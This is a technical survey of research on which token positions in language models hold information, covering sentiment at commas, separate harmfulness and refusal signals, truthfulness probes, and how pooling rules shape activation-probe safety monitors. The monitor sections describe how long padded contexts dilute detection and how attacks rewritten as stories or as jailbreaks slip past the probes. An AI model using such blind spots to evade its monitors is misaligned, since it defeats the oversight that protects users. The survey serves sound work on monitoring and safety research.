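Some image generators have tokens that act as registers, although nobody added them for that purpose. Qwen-Image turns a written prompt into a picture by gradually removing noise. It wraps the prompt in a chat template and runs the result through a vision-language model. Five template tokens that follow the prompt then enter the generator along with it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* that, on a benchmark of short prompts, these five tokens received 76 per cent of the attention from image tokens to text. On prompts averaging 82 tokens, the share fell to 29 per cent, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention as a prompt token.

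The template tokens carry very little information about the prompt when they enter the generator. Li and colleagues replaced them with their average over 100 other prompts, and most of the pictures barely changed. A few showed the wrong object or the wrong number of objects.

For the prompt "An apple", the researchers stopped the generator's template tokens from attending to the prompt, and the apple still appeared. When they stopped the template tokens from attending to the image tokens, the apple was lost within the first two blocks. They conclude that the prompt's meaning passes into the image tokens in the first block and from there into the template tokens in the second, where later layers can read it. A probe on the template tokens would therefore give very different results before and after these two blocks.

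The blocking experiment used a single-step version of the model. Template tokens that can't attend to the image may end up with abnormal vectors, and since so much attention goes to them, this alone could ruin the picture. A more direct test of the explanation would be to insert the template tokens from a banana picture after the second block and check whether the apple turns into a banana.

A pruning experiment on the full model gives some independent support. Li and colleagues switched off 288 of the generator's 1,440 attention heads for the last 80 per cent of the steps. Removing the heads that attended most to the prompt lowered the score on the short-prompt benchmark from 76.1 to 75.5, while removing those that attended most to the template tokens lowered it to 69.6. Removing heads at random lowered it to 51.3, probably because this also removed heads that pass information between parts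 of the image.

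## Token positions where language models gather information

Because of causal masking, a language model can't represent a whole statement before its last word. In "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", the word "parties" is the first token that can represent what John hates. The comma that follows has almost no meaning of its own to represent.

The comma may still be a good place to look for information about John. To predict whether "and avoids" or "and attends" comes next, the model has to bring information about the phrase into the comma's vector. Later tokens can read that information by attending to the comma alone instead of to each word of the phrase. This takes two rounds of attention, one to move the information from the phrase to the comma and another, in a later layer, to move it from the comma to a later token.

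A model doesn't have to use this route, since every later token can attend directly to "hates". A summary at the comma also can't depend on later text. If a prompt ends with the question "Who would enjoy a quiet evening?", the vectors at the earlier sentences' tokens are the same as with any other question. They help answer it only if the model has stored general information in them, such as each person's attitude to parties.

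### Sentiment stored at commas

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) tested whether a model uses such summaries. The researchers gave Pythia-2.8b short stories about two people who love or hate parties. Each story ends with an invitation to a gala and words such as "John feels very". They measured the difference between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous" as the next word.

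They froze the attention weights, so that later tokens attended to each comma exactly as before, and replaced the value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences. Replacing the vectors for whole phrases such as "John hates parties," reduced the gap by 75 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the words alone and 37 per cent for the two commas alone.

The commas had as much effect as the words because they already held a copy of the sentiment when later tokens attended to them. When only the words or only the commas were changed, the other still supplied the original sentiment. The two separate effects add up to the effect of changing both, which suggests that the model draws on two sources of about equal strength. Freezing the attention weights makes the effects more likely to add up this way, because each head then outputs a fixed weighted sum of the value vectors. Without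 freezing, the model could have shifted its attention away from an altered comma.

The balance between full stops and the phrases before them changes with distance. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text about a hat into stories with full stops after the preferences, then divided the effect of patching the full stops by that of patching the phrases. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. It could have risen because the full stops became more influential or because the phrases became less so, and 22 tokens is very short compared with the contexts of current models. Still, the result gives some reason to expect summaries to matter more in long prompts.

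The researchers also used one-sentence film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62 per cent, while removing it only at commas lowered it to 82 per cent. By that measure, commas account for nearly half of the direction's contribution. The gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" fell by 71 per cent when the direction was removed from every token and by 18 per cent when it was removed only at commas, which puts the commas' share at about a quarter.

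Replacing each comma's entire vector with an average one lowered accuracy by 19 points, barely more than removing only the sentiment direction. The commas therefore seem to contribute almost entirely sentiment to this task. Words can also act as summary tokens. In GPT-2 small, the word "movie" near the end of a prompt collected the sentiment of the review before it.

### Punctuation matters much more in some models

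*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. The models answered logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" All three performed close to chance at first, so the researchers fine-tuned them on the task.

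Punctuation counted as necessary at a layer if zeroing the vectors of the full stops and question mark ruined the answers, and as sufficient if zeroing every other vector did not ruin them. It was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24 and in none of Gemma's. It was sufficient but not necessary in three of Gemma's layers, so other tokens there held the same information.

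Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient by itself in layer 4 and the last five layers. In the example above, the question mark is also the last token of the prompt. If the model answers from that position, its last layers have to depend on whatever token is there. The full stops, which were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, are better evidence of summaries in the middle of a text.

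Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the vector of the first full stop between two prompts. For example, they replaced the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the prompt that supplied the new full stop about 60 per cent of the time at layer 4, but only about 20 per cent at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap had little effect in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the words of the first sentence lost much of its effect at the same layer, which is consistent with information moving from the words to the full stop.

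Why the models differ is unclear. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with shorter context windows compress text earlier, but they list a longer window for DeepSeek (16,000 tokens) than for Gemma (8,000), the reverse of the order this explanation requires. They also trained the models differently, updating all of GPT-2's weights but using a lighter method for the other two. The sufficiency test also sets all the other vectors to zero, which removes the attention sink at the first token. Some models need that sink, so a model can fail the test even if its punctuation holds the right information.

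### Harmfulness and refusal, a few tokens apart

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the last token of the user's message in a chat model mainly encodes harmfulness, while the last template token before the reply mainly encodes refusal, even though both tokens can attend to the whole request.

They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. These models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, which makes the two concepts hard to separate. The researchers therefore collected exceptions. At each position and layer, they computed the average vector $c_{\text{refused}}$ of harmful requests that the model refused and the average vector $c_{\text{accepted}}$ of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average an exception was closer to, for example with the score

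$$s(h) = \cos(h, c_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(h, c_{\text{accepted}})$$

A positive score means that the request's vector $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. The exceptions changed sides between the two positions:

| Request | At the last message token, closer to | At the last template token, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
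| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports results for neighbouring positions. Only the last message token sorted both types of exception by harmfulness in all the models.

Another possible reason that accepted harmful requests cluster with harmless ones at the last template token is that the model has misclassified them as harmless. In that case, the position would still encode harmfulness, but with errors.

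Steering experiments help to decide between these explanations. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the last message token. Adding either this direction or a refusal direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals alone could not show that the directions differ. However, they found that the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

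The researchers then asked the model whether each request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No", which a direction that represented harmfulness should not do.

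This test has a weakness, because "No" can either answer the question or begin a refusal. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that a true refusal would mean declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. Without the two fixed options, they expected the steered model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". The experiment is therefore better evidence that the directions differ than that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse.

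Researchers who read only the final token could easily confuse harmfulness with refusal. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 3 of 100 harmless ones, and its final token encodes whether it will refuse but nothing else about harm. A probe trained on that token to detect harmful requests would classify 95 harmful and 97 harmless requests correctly, an accuracy of 96 per cent. The researchers would probably report that the final token represents harmfulness. But the probe would miss all five harmful requests that the model accepted, which are the ones a safety monitor most needs to catch.

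The researcher could also wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had stopped the model from recognizing harm. If fine-tuning made the model accept more harmful requests, the probe's score would fall. But Zhao and colleagues found that such fine-tuning had little effect on the harmfulness signal at the last message token.

On harmful requests with persuasive wording, a detector built from that signal was right 75 per cent of the time for Qwen2, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and covers positions in the reply as well as the prompt.

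### Reading truthfulness at the answer

Researchers who try to detect false answers have often probed the last token of the question or of the reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, instead probed the exact-answer tokens. A token belongs to the exact answer if changing it would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring everything the model writes afterwards. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford".

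They tested four Mistral and Llama 3 models on ten datasets and chose the best layer separately for each position. The table gives the AUROC for the chat versions of Mistral-7b and Llama 3 8b on trivia and mathematics questions:

| Position of the probe | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
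| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact-answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The exact answer was the best position in all four cases, but its lead over the next best ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. Researchers who tested only Llama 3 on trivia might have concluded that the choice of position hardly matters.

Causal masking accounts for part of the pattern. If a model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, the vector at the end of the question is identical both times because that position can't attend to the answer. A probe there can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. Within the answer, probes worked better on the last token than on the first, presumably because only the last token can attend to the whole answer. Probes on the token just after the answer worked about as well as those on its last token.

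The signal is weaker at the end of the reply, possibly because the model has little use for the information by then. Masking doesn't explain the difference, since the final token can attend to the answer too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly objects to probes that rely on the model to carry the signal to a statement's final full stop. In "Boston is in the US.", it recommends reading immediately after "in the", where the sentence becomes true or false. It also finds that existing probes confidently label words such as "the" and "of" as true or false before the sentence contains a claim. For whole sentences, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that using the last token gave similar patterns to combining several tokens, but a weaker signal.

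Exact-answer tokens are harder to use than tokens at a fixed position. Orgad and colleagues needed a language model to find them in the finished reply, and an essay or piece of advice may not have a single exact answer.

A high score at the answer also doesn't show what the probe responds to. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026) trained probes on 12 models, then blocked later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". Some of the probes' predictions flipped, while others hardly changed.

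Sorting the cases by whether the verdict flipped guarantees that the two groups will differ in this test, but a separate test supports the distinction. When Luo, Peng and colleagues ran the model on its answer alone, without the question, verdicts that had depended on the question changed substantially, and the others stayed about the same. A probe that gives the same verdict without the question can't be checking whether the answer fits the question. It may be detecting how plausible the answer sounds, or whether it resembles answers that the model tends to get wrong.

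Verdicts depended on the question more often for well-known subjects, and the models also answered questions about those subjects more accurately. The same token position can therefore provide different evidence for familiar and obscure facts, even though a researcher would call both "truthfulness".

### Where a model processes a text and where it answers

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) compared the tokens of an input text with the tokens of the model's answer. They gave Llama-3.1, OLMO-2 and Qwen-2.5 models short texts with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a scenario is plausible. At each layer, they trained one probe on the average vector of the text and another on the average vector of the answer to predict the correct judgement, whether or not the model had given it.

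The prompts put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples. Across these versions, probe accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way for the text tokens and 2.2 for the answer tokens. Causal masking prevents an instruction that comes after the text from affecting the text's vectors, so the small variation suggests that putting the instruction first changes little about what a probe can read from those vectors.

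The probes on answer tokens also tracked the model's behaviour much better. Their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the model's own accuracy, compared with −0.15 for the probes on text tokens. Part of this difference may arise because the answer is the word "yes" or "no", so a probe that reads the vector at that token could match the model's accuracy just by recognizing the word. Agreement between these probes and the model's answers was highest in the early layers, where word identity is easiest to read.

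Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention to the instruction. Blocking it only for the text tokens lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points. Blocking it for all later tokens lowered accuracy by 58 points, from about 66 per cent to about 8, although probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points for the text and 3 points for the answer. Random guessing between yes and no would score about 50 per cent, so the model must usually have stopped giving a valid answer. This shows that the answer tokens must attend to the instruction for the model to give the right kind of answer, but it is weaker evidence about how the model reaches its judgement.

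A researcher who wants to know what a model has extracted from a text should include the text's tokens. Answer tokens are more useful for predicting what the model will say, though they predict it less well on some tasks. On stories that test whether a model can track a character's beliefs, the correlation with behaviour was only 0.22 even for the answer tokens.

### How training changes the useful positions

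Training can increase the information at some token positions much more than at others. Waldis and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had much more information about the task in their answer tokens than the base models did, but only slightly more in their text tokens. Larger models also had more information, though the difference between positions was smaller. From the smallest to the largest Qwen-2.5 model, the information increased by 46 per cent in the answer tokens and 30 per cent in the text tokens.

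The refusal signal at the last template token probably depends on chat training too. A base model trained on little or no text containing the template is unlikely to have learned to gather information there. A researcher who chooses a position by testing the base model could therefore miss the one that matters most in the chat model.

For factual knowledge, the important positions seem to change much less. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions given further training. At each layer and position, the researchers patched the activation from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and measured how far the model's judgement moved towards true. The largest effects were at the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token.

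The resulting maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 on seven datasets. These correlations probably overstate the similarity somewhat, because Du and colleagues first set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the two maps agree automatically wherever both effects were small. The largest difference at any single site ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 across the datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1, and in five of the seven it was outside the subject and object tokens.

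Post-training may change how a model represents information even when the position stays the same. Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but copying the other way often failed. The direction that separates true from false statements was similar in both models. The refusal direction was different, and the one found in the base model had limited effect in the post-trained model. A researcher who moves from a base model to its chat version can probably keep the same positions for simple facts, but should choose the position again and retrain the probe for refusal.

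## Combining scores from many tokens

A probe that reads every token of a 500-token prompt produces 500 scores, but a safety monitor has to make one decision about the prompt. It needs a pooling rule that turns the scores into a single number. Every rule relies on an assumption about where in a text the evidence lies, and a rule that works on short messages can fail almost completely on long documents.

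### Six pooling rules

Let $z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$ be a linear probe's score for the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens. Here $h_t$ is the token's activation, and a positive score means "harmful". These are the most common rules:

| Rule | Pooled score | Suits texts in which |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $z_T$ | the model has gathered the evidence at the end |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ | most tokens carry some evidence |
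| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | one token is enough |
| Moving average | $\max_t e_t$, with $e_t = a z_t + (1-a)\,e_{t-1}$ | several tokens in a row carry evidence |
| Attention-weighted | $\sum_t \alpha_t z_t$, with $\alpha_t = e^{q \cdot h_t} / \sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}$ | the probe can learn which tokens matter |
| Rolling window | $\max_t \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} z_j$ | a stretch of about $k$ tokens carries evidence |

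In the moving average, $a$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value gives more weight to the newest token. In the attention-weighted rule, $q$ is a second vector that the probe learns along with $w$. A simpler variant, the softmax rule, uses the score $z_t$ in place of $q \cdot h_t$, so the highest-scoring tokens get the most weight.

With a linear probe, averaging the tokens' scores gives the same result as scoring their average activation, but taking the maximum before scoring can give a different result from taking it after. One method in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens and classifies the resulting vector. Suppose one token has the activation (3, 0), another has (0, 3), and the probe's weight vector $w$ is (1, 1). Each token scores 3, but the combined vector (3, 3) scores 6, although no token had that activation.

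### Dilution and false alarms

Suppose a monitor flags any text with a pooled score above 0, and a request it should catch spans 20 consecutive tokens in the middle of a text. Those tokens score +5 each, and all the others score −1. In a 100-token text, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80) / 100 = +0.2, just enough for the monitor to flag it. In a 10,000-token text, the mean is (100 − 9,980) / 10,000, or about −0.99, so the monitor misses the request. The maximum is +5 in both texts, so a monitor that used the maximum would flag both.

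The next table adds the other rules, with $a = 0.5$ for the moving average and a window of 10 tokens. The last column shows a harmless 10,000-token text in which one token scores +5 by mistake.

| Rule | 20 tokens in 100 | 20 tokens in 10,000 | 1 stray token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.2 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Moving average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2 |
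| Softmax | 4.9 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| Rolling window | 5 | 5 | −0.4 |

The last-token rule fails here only because the example gives the last token a score of −1. A real model might have moved information about the request to that position.

The softmax rule slows dilution as the text gets longer but doesn't prevent it. A token that scores +5 gets about 403 ($e^6$) times the weight of one that scores −1, so the 20 tokens together receive 99 per cent of the weight in the short text and 45 per cent in the long one. In a text of a million tokens they would receive less than 1 per cent, and the pooled score would fall to −0.95. An attention-weighted probe has the same weakness because its weights must also sum to 1.

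The maximum never loses the request, but it gives a harmless text one chance per token to cause a false alarm. If each token does so independently with probability $p$, the chance that a text of $T$ tokens triggers the monitor is

$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

If $p$, the false alarm rate per token, is 1 in 10,000 and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 per cent in a text of 100 tokens and 63 per cent in a text of 10,000. To bring the longer text back to 1 per cent, the researcher would have to raise the threshold until $p$ fell to about one in a million, and the probe would then miss more real attacks. In practice false alarms cluster, since a medical article may contain dozens of alarming words and a recipe none. The real rate for texts of 10,000 tokens would therefore be lower than 63 per cent, but the rate would still rise with length.

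The same problem affects monitors that check a reply while the model is writing it. If the monitor stops the reply the first time a running score exceeds the threshold, it is taking a maximum over time, even when each running score is an average.

### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these rules on far longer texts. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts and left out very long ones, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory.

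The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code from public repositories. For the long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

Most of the probes first pass each activation through a small two-layer network. Several heads, each with its own learned weights, then pool the results separately, and the probe adds up their outputs. In the maximum-based version, each head uses the token it scores highest. The mean and moving-average probes are linear. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the version that did best on a validation set.

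| Probe | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Multi-turn attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 |
| Maximum | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 |
| Rolling window with attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |

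The probe that averaged the scores missed nearly every long attack, as the dilution example would suggest. The attention probe missed 88 per cent of the long attacks and flagged no harmless long prompts, which contradicts the paper's description of attention as "overtriggering" on long texts. A probe that used attention in training and the maximum in testing missed no long attacks but flagged 44 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

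The probe with 20 heads probably raised so many false alarms because it adds up 20 maxima, each of which tends to rise with the length of the text. Kramár and colleagues also set the threshold on a validation set without long prompts, so it was probably too low for a text of 900,000 tokens. A threshold that rose with length might fix some of these probes, but the paper doesn't test one.

Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average as the score. This keeps distant text from diluting a short request and gives one stray token less influence than a plain maximum would. An attention probe trained on long prompts had similar errors but took 22 times the resources to train. Attention probes can therefore handle long texts, but in this experiment those trained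 on short texts did not.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best design, which also relied on maxima, missed 4.8 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.7 per cent of harmless long prompts. This result is weaker evidence that a probe can generalize from short texts to long ones, because the search received feedback from some long texts.

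The probes still made many errors on other changes in the test data. In the multi-turn attacks, a conversation starts harmlessly and becomes malicious over several messages. The two probes that missed the fewest of these attacks also raised the most false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe that switched from attention to the maximum missed 3 per cent of the attacks and flagged 70 per cent of the harmless conversations, and the moving-average probe missed 5 per cent and flagged 75 per cent. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the rolling-window probe missed 42 per cent of them. Known jailbreaks, which are prompt changes designed to get past safeguards, defeated the rolling-window probe only 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the probe that used the mean.

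A better pooling rule probably can't fix all of these errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same texts, still missed 14 per cent of the multi-turn attacks and 21 per cent of the stories. If the activations at each token barely distinguish a disguised attack from an ordinary story, no way of combining the token scores will recover the difference.

Taking the maximum also offers no advantage when the test texts resemble the training texts. On a set of ordinary classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, attention probes had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the versions based on the maximum.

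### Do probes react to isolated keywords?

A probe that relies on its highest-scoring tokens may be detecting alarming words instead of harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one way to reduce this risk in probes that guard Anthropic's Claude models. During training, the probe averages its scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

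The training data have one label for each whole conversation, so the probe also needs a way to learn which part is harmful. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. If every position counted equally, training would push the scores in the shared paragraph towards 50 per cent. The training loss therefore gives each window a weight proportional to $e^{\bar z_t}$, so windows the probe already scores as harmless hardly count. In the tests, the window and the weighting each made attacks less likely to succeed, and using both worked best. When deployed, the probe uses a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

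He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that this weighting still lets a few high-scoring words decide the result. During training, their method averages the eight highest-scoring windows. It also penalizes uneven scores in harmless conversations:

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}$$

where $p_t$ gives more weight to windows with higher scores and $\mu$ is the weighted average. A harmless conversation with one sharp peak gets a large penalty. The researchers don't apply the penalty to harmful conversations, where the evidence may lie in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up question.

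He and colleagues say that using eight windows requires several pieces of evidence to agree, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, and the rule can pick eight neighbours. One extreme token raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it by the same amount, so those windows can fill all eight places. The variance penalty addresses isolated peaks more directly.

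The method nevertheless improved detection, which He and colleagues measured with a version of AUROC that covers only false alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent. On two sets of biology conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the average score rose from 65.4 to 78.8 per cent with the eight-window rule, and to 82.2 per cent when the penalty was added. The new method also computes one training loss per conversation instead of one per window, which may account for part of the first gain.

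The new method showed a smaller gain on the most direct test of the keyword explanation. The researchers put 64 terms associated with biological weapons in harmless contexts, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and translations, and kept 448 prompts that a model had rated clearly innocent. Every probe and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. The new method beat the sliding-window probe by 1.5 points of ordinary AUROC on Llama 3.1 and 2.7 on Qwen3, but it came second on both models. The evidence that probes react to keywords is therefore stronger than the evidence that this method stops them from doing so.

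The remaining false alarms included long discussions between experts and conversations about a game in which the player spreads a virus. The expert discussions contain technical terms throughout, so requiring sustained evidence doesn't help much.

He and colleagues also found that simpler rules often worked better on texts shorter than their biology and chemistry conversations, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. They tested Llama 3.1 on six general test sets with texts of about 300 tokens. The softmax rule scored highest on three, and the mean, attention and the new method each scored highest on one. The rolling-window attention rule, which had done well for Gemini, scored 19.6 per cent on one of the biology sets, compared with 53.5 for softmax and 68.3 for the new method. That comparison used a different model and read all its layers instead of one, so it doesn't contradict the Gemini result,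 but it is a reason to test the rule again before using it elsewhere.

### Choosing which tokens to pool

Before combining scores, a researcher has to decide which tokens count at all. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on Llama 3.1 8B for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They used a different token mask, or set of eligible tokens, for each:

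- For deception, the training examples contain a true statement cut off before its end, after a system prompt that calls the assistant either honest or deceptive. The mask covers only the statement. If it included the system prompt, the probe could just read the word "deceptive".
- For high-stakes situations, the mask covers all the words of the conversation but no template tokens. These are identical in both classes and made up 53 per cent of the tokens in a training example, so including them would have diluted the average.
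- For sycophancy, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, and the assistant agrees or gives a different answer. The mask covers only the reply, because a probe that read the user's claim could score well by detecting whether the claim is false.

The words of the statement or reply can still carry information about what came before. In the deception examples, the two versions of the statement are identical, so any difference a probe detects there comes from the system prompt.

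The next table shows AUROC on test data that differ from the training data. The first three result columns use logistic regression, which learns a boundary between the classes, and the last two use the difference between the class averages as the probe's direction.

| Test | Last | Mean | Attention | Last, difference | Mean, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, identical answers | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
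| Deception, different answers | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| High-stakes conversations | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Last-token pooling did worst on high-stakes conversations, where clues can appear anywhere. It did well on sycophancy, where the replies follow a fixed pattern such as "I think 18 − 12 = 5" and differ only at the end. Averaging over all tokens dilutes that difference with words that every reply shares. The last token beat the mean by 0.08 with probes based on class averages, but by only 0.02 with logistic regression.

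Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer for each behaviour by testing mean-pooled activations. This may have put last-token pooling at a disadvantage, since the best layer can differ between token positions. That makes last-token pooling's good result on sycophancy more convincing, and its poor results on other behaviours may partly be due to the choice of layer.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found a similar pattern on Llama 3.3 70B. Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, with small differences between them, and using the last token was consistently bad. On a medical dataset, the maximum did nearly as well as the best rules, possibly because specific words reveal the stakes.

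In principle, attention pooling should match or beat both simpler rules. If $q$ is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the mean. The research group EleutherAI publishes a version of the attention probe that also has a learned preference for early or late positions, which can make the probe use only the last token. In EleutherAI's tests, the mean beat the last token on one group of datasets and did worse on another, and attention with eight heads roughly matched whichever was better.

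But a probe that can represent the best rule doesn't always learn it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that learned attention was consistently worse than the mean at detecting unsafe replies, and that the gap remained large on long replies. A probe with a single head has to learn both which tokens to weight and which features to detect from a limited number of labelled texts, so it can easily learn weights that work only on texts like its training texts.

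A researcher can also choose the pooling method empirically. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested last-token and mean pooling at every layer and used cross-validation to pick the best combination. Their probes detected an error planted earlier in an arithmetic problem with an AUROC above 0.98 in five model variants. The same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong, so a pooling rule chosen for detecting errors may work poorly for predicting their consequences.

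### What attention weights show

Researchers can display an attention probe's weights as a heatmap over the text, and readers naturally take the map to show where the evidence is. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy examples, the probe put 38% of its weight on the word in the reply that repeats the user's answer.

The weight alone doesn't show how much that word affected the result. If a token has weight $\alpha$ and score $z$, and the pooled score is $S$, then removing the token from the average lowers the pooled score by

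$$\frac{\alpha\,(z - S)}{1-\alpha}$$

Removing a token with a weight of 0.38 lowers the pooled score $S$ by about 0.61 times the difference between the token's score $z$ and $S$. If $z$ is 5 points above $S$, the pooled score falls by about 3 points. If the two are equal, it doesn't change, even if the token is bright on the heatmap.

A token with a large effect, such as a full stop, may hold information gathered from earlier words. To find out which words supplied that information, a researcher has to change the words and run the model again.

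Studies of attention inside language models support the same caution. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses attention weights only to describe which tokens a head attends to, and uses interventions to find what depends on the head. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) finds that misleading words tend to receive more attention than average. But suppressing the words with the most attention worked poorly as a remedy, and finding the harmful words required leaving out words one at a time. The equivalent test is easy to run on a probe, because recomputing a pooled score without one token takes almost no time.

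The weights can also point to a shortcut, which helps the classifier but isn't evidence for the concept. EleutherAI found that its probe attended to words that reveal gender in a dataset of short biographies, which researchers commonly use to predict people's occupations. The word "she" may improve accuracy because some occupations have more women than others, but it doesn't describe the work a particular person does. Adding heads tended to raise accuracy but also to spread the weights over more tokens, which made the maps harder to interpret.

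The sycophancy probe may also rely on a shortcut, which is to detect whether a reply repeats the user's answer. Every sycophantic reply does, but so did 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic training examples, where the reply agreed with a user who was right. A probe that detected only repetition would score sycophantic replies the same as those 29 per cent and higher than the other 71 per cent. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86.

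The attention probe scored 0.86 on the arithmetic test. If that test contains a similar share of honest agreement, a probe that only detects whether the response repeats the user's answer would do at least as well. The attention probe scored 0.97 on examples like those in training, so it must have learned something more there. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't rule out the repetition shortcut. Doing so would require measuring how well the probe separates sycophantic from honest agreement, since both repeat the user's answer.

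## Layer and token choices in recent safety audits

A safety audit looks for unintended or concealed behaviour in a model. Auditors who read activations usually pick a layer for one of four reasons: a ready-made tool exists only for that layer, an earlier paper used it, it did best when they compared layers, or changing its activations changed what the model did. Using an existing tool or an earlier paper's layer makes an audit easier, but it doesn't show that the layer contains what the auditors are looking for.

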